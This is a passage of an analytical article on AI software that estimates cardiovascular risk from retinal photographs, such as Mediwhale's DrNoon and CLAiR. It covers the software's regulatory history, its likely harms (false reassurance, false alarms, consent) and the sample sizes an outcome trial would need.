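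Doctors elsewhere were using the software well before that. South Korea conditionally accepted it in April 2023 and postponed the formal evaluation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mediwhale 'Doctor Noon'... Selected as a New Medical Technology with Evaluation Postponed*. BioSpectrum Asia's *Korean startup Mediwhale secures $12 M* reports more than 7,200 uses at 57 institutions by August 2024. Private reimbursement had started in June 2023, so this works out at about nine uses a month at each institution. European certification followed in May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mediwale's DrNoon Approved as 'Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Medical Device'*.

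### Cardiovascular risk and the cuff objection

Developers had good reasons to predict cardiovascular risk instead of blood pressure. A cuff already measures blood pressure, and the published models' errors are too large to meet the standard for cuffs. Risk calculators need several facts about the patient and often a blood test, and the Australian researchers argue that general practices lack the time to collect these. Only about a quarter of the study's participants had ever had a cardiovascular risk assessment.

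A nurse can also estimate risk with a cuff and a short list of questions, using a version of the WHO risk score that needs no laboratory test. This weakens the case for retinal photographs but doesn't rule them out, since 87.5% of the doctors in the Australian study ranked this version as their least preferred. A photograph could be more convenient, and the AUCs suggest that it predicts events nearly as well as the laboratory version of the score.

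A person with a high retinal score still needs the conventional assessment, because the score doesn't show what to treat. One patient may need blood pressure tablets, another a statin, and a third help to stop smoking. McConnell says that CLAiR "would not replace the standard cardiovascular risk evaluation" and that patients will benefit only if eye clinics have clear ways to refer them to a doctor. Used this way, a retinal score prompts a visit to a doctor. A poster in the optician's window or a cuff reading could do the same at much lower cost, though no study described here compared either with a retinal score.

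MedPath's *Mediwhale Pursues FDA Approval for AI Retinal Scan to Detect Cardiovascular Risk* reports that Mediwhale's target group is people aged 45 to 65. Many people that age have a borderline risk, and a doctor may be unsure whether to treat them, so additional information could matter more than it would for an 80-year-old. Tseng and colleagues found the largest gain in the C-statistic (0.023) in people aged 40 to 64, which supports this choice, though the gain is small.

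### Harms

The most serious likely harm is false reassurance. In the example with 300 cases of hypertension, 122 people with the condition get a negative result, and some may then skip a blood pressure check. Suppose 70% of people would have had their pressure measured that year anyway, so the photograph can help only the other 30%. If half of those it flags follow up, about 27 more people with hypertension get a check (178 × 0.3 × 0.5). Of the 122 people missed, about 85 would have had a check without the photograph. If more than about a third of them now skip it, the programme reduces the number of people with hypertension who get checked.

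Clear wording on the result could reduce this risk. The FDA's document for HeartLung's software states that the software is not intended to rule out the risk of cardiovascular disease. A retinal report could similarly tell people that a low score doesn't replace a blood pressure check. It is unclear whether patients would heed this wording. Participants in the Australian study received a printed code that linked to their report, and some asked for a fuller explanation of how the software had reached its result.

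False alarms take up time and cause worry. In Toku's trial, the reported percentages imply that CLAiR flagged about 296 people and that the standard calculator put about 89 of them below the cut-off. Each of those 89 might need a doctor's appointment and a blood test to learn that they did not qualify for treatment. If a doctor follows up a false alarm about hypertension with only one cuff reading, a nervous patient may get a high reading and start tablets unnecessarily.

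Someone who visits an optician for new glasses may not want to learn their risk of a heart attack. The version of DrNoon certified in Europe combines software for eye disease and cardiovascular risk, so a single photograph can be used to assess both. Clinics can ask for separate consent to each analysis before taking the photograph. They also need to decide what to do with stored photographs, because the patients agreed to an eye examination and may be hard to contact. Even a wrong finding can have consequences, such as changing how a patient must answer a question on an insurance form.

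### What an outcome trial would involve

None of these clinic studies randomised people to receive a retinal result, so they can't show whether receiving one prevents strokes or heart attacks, or even lowers blood pressure. Tseng and colleagues counted cardiovascular events, but nobody in UK Biobank received treatment because of a Reti-CVD score.

A trial that counts heart attacks and strokes would have to be enormous. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

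n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who have an event in each group, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual significance level. In UK Biobank, about 2.7% of people would have had an event within five years. If retinal screening prevented one event in twenty, that share would fall to 2.565%, and the trial would need about 220,000 people in each group. One in twenty is optimistic, because screening would change treatment for only a minority.

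A smaller trial could measure an earlier step. Researchers could randomly assign opticians' practices to offer either a cuff check or a retinal score with referral, then count how many customers had been newly diagnosed with hypertension and treated by their doctors a year later. To distinguish a rate of 10% from 13%, they would need about 1,800 people in each group, and somewhat more because customers of the same practice resemble each other. A third group offered neither would show whether the cuff check or the photograph had any effect.
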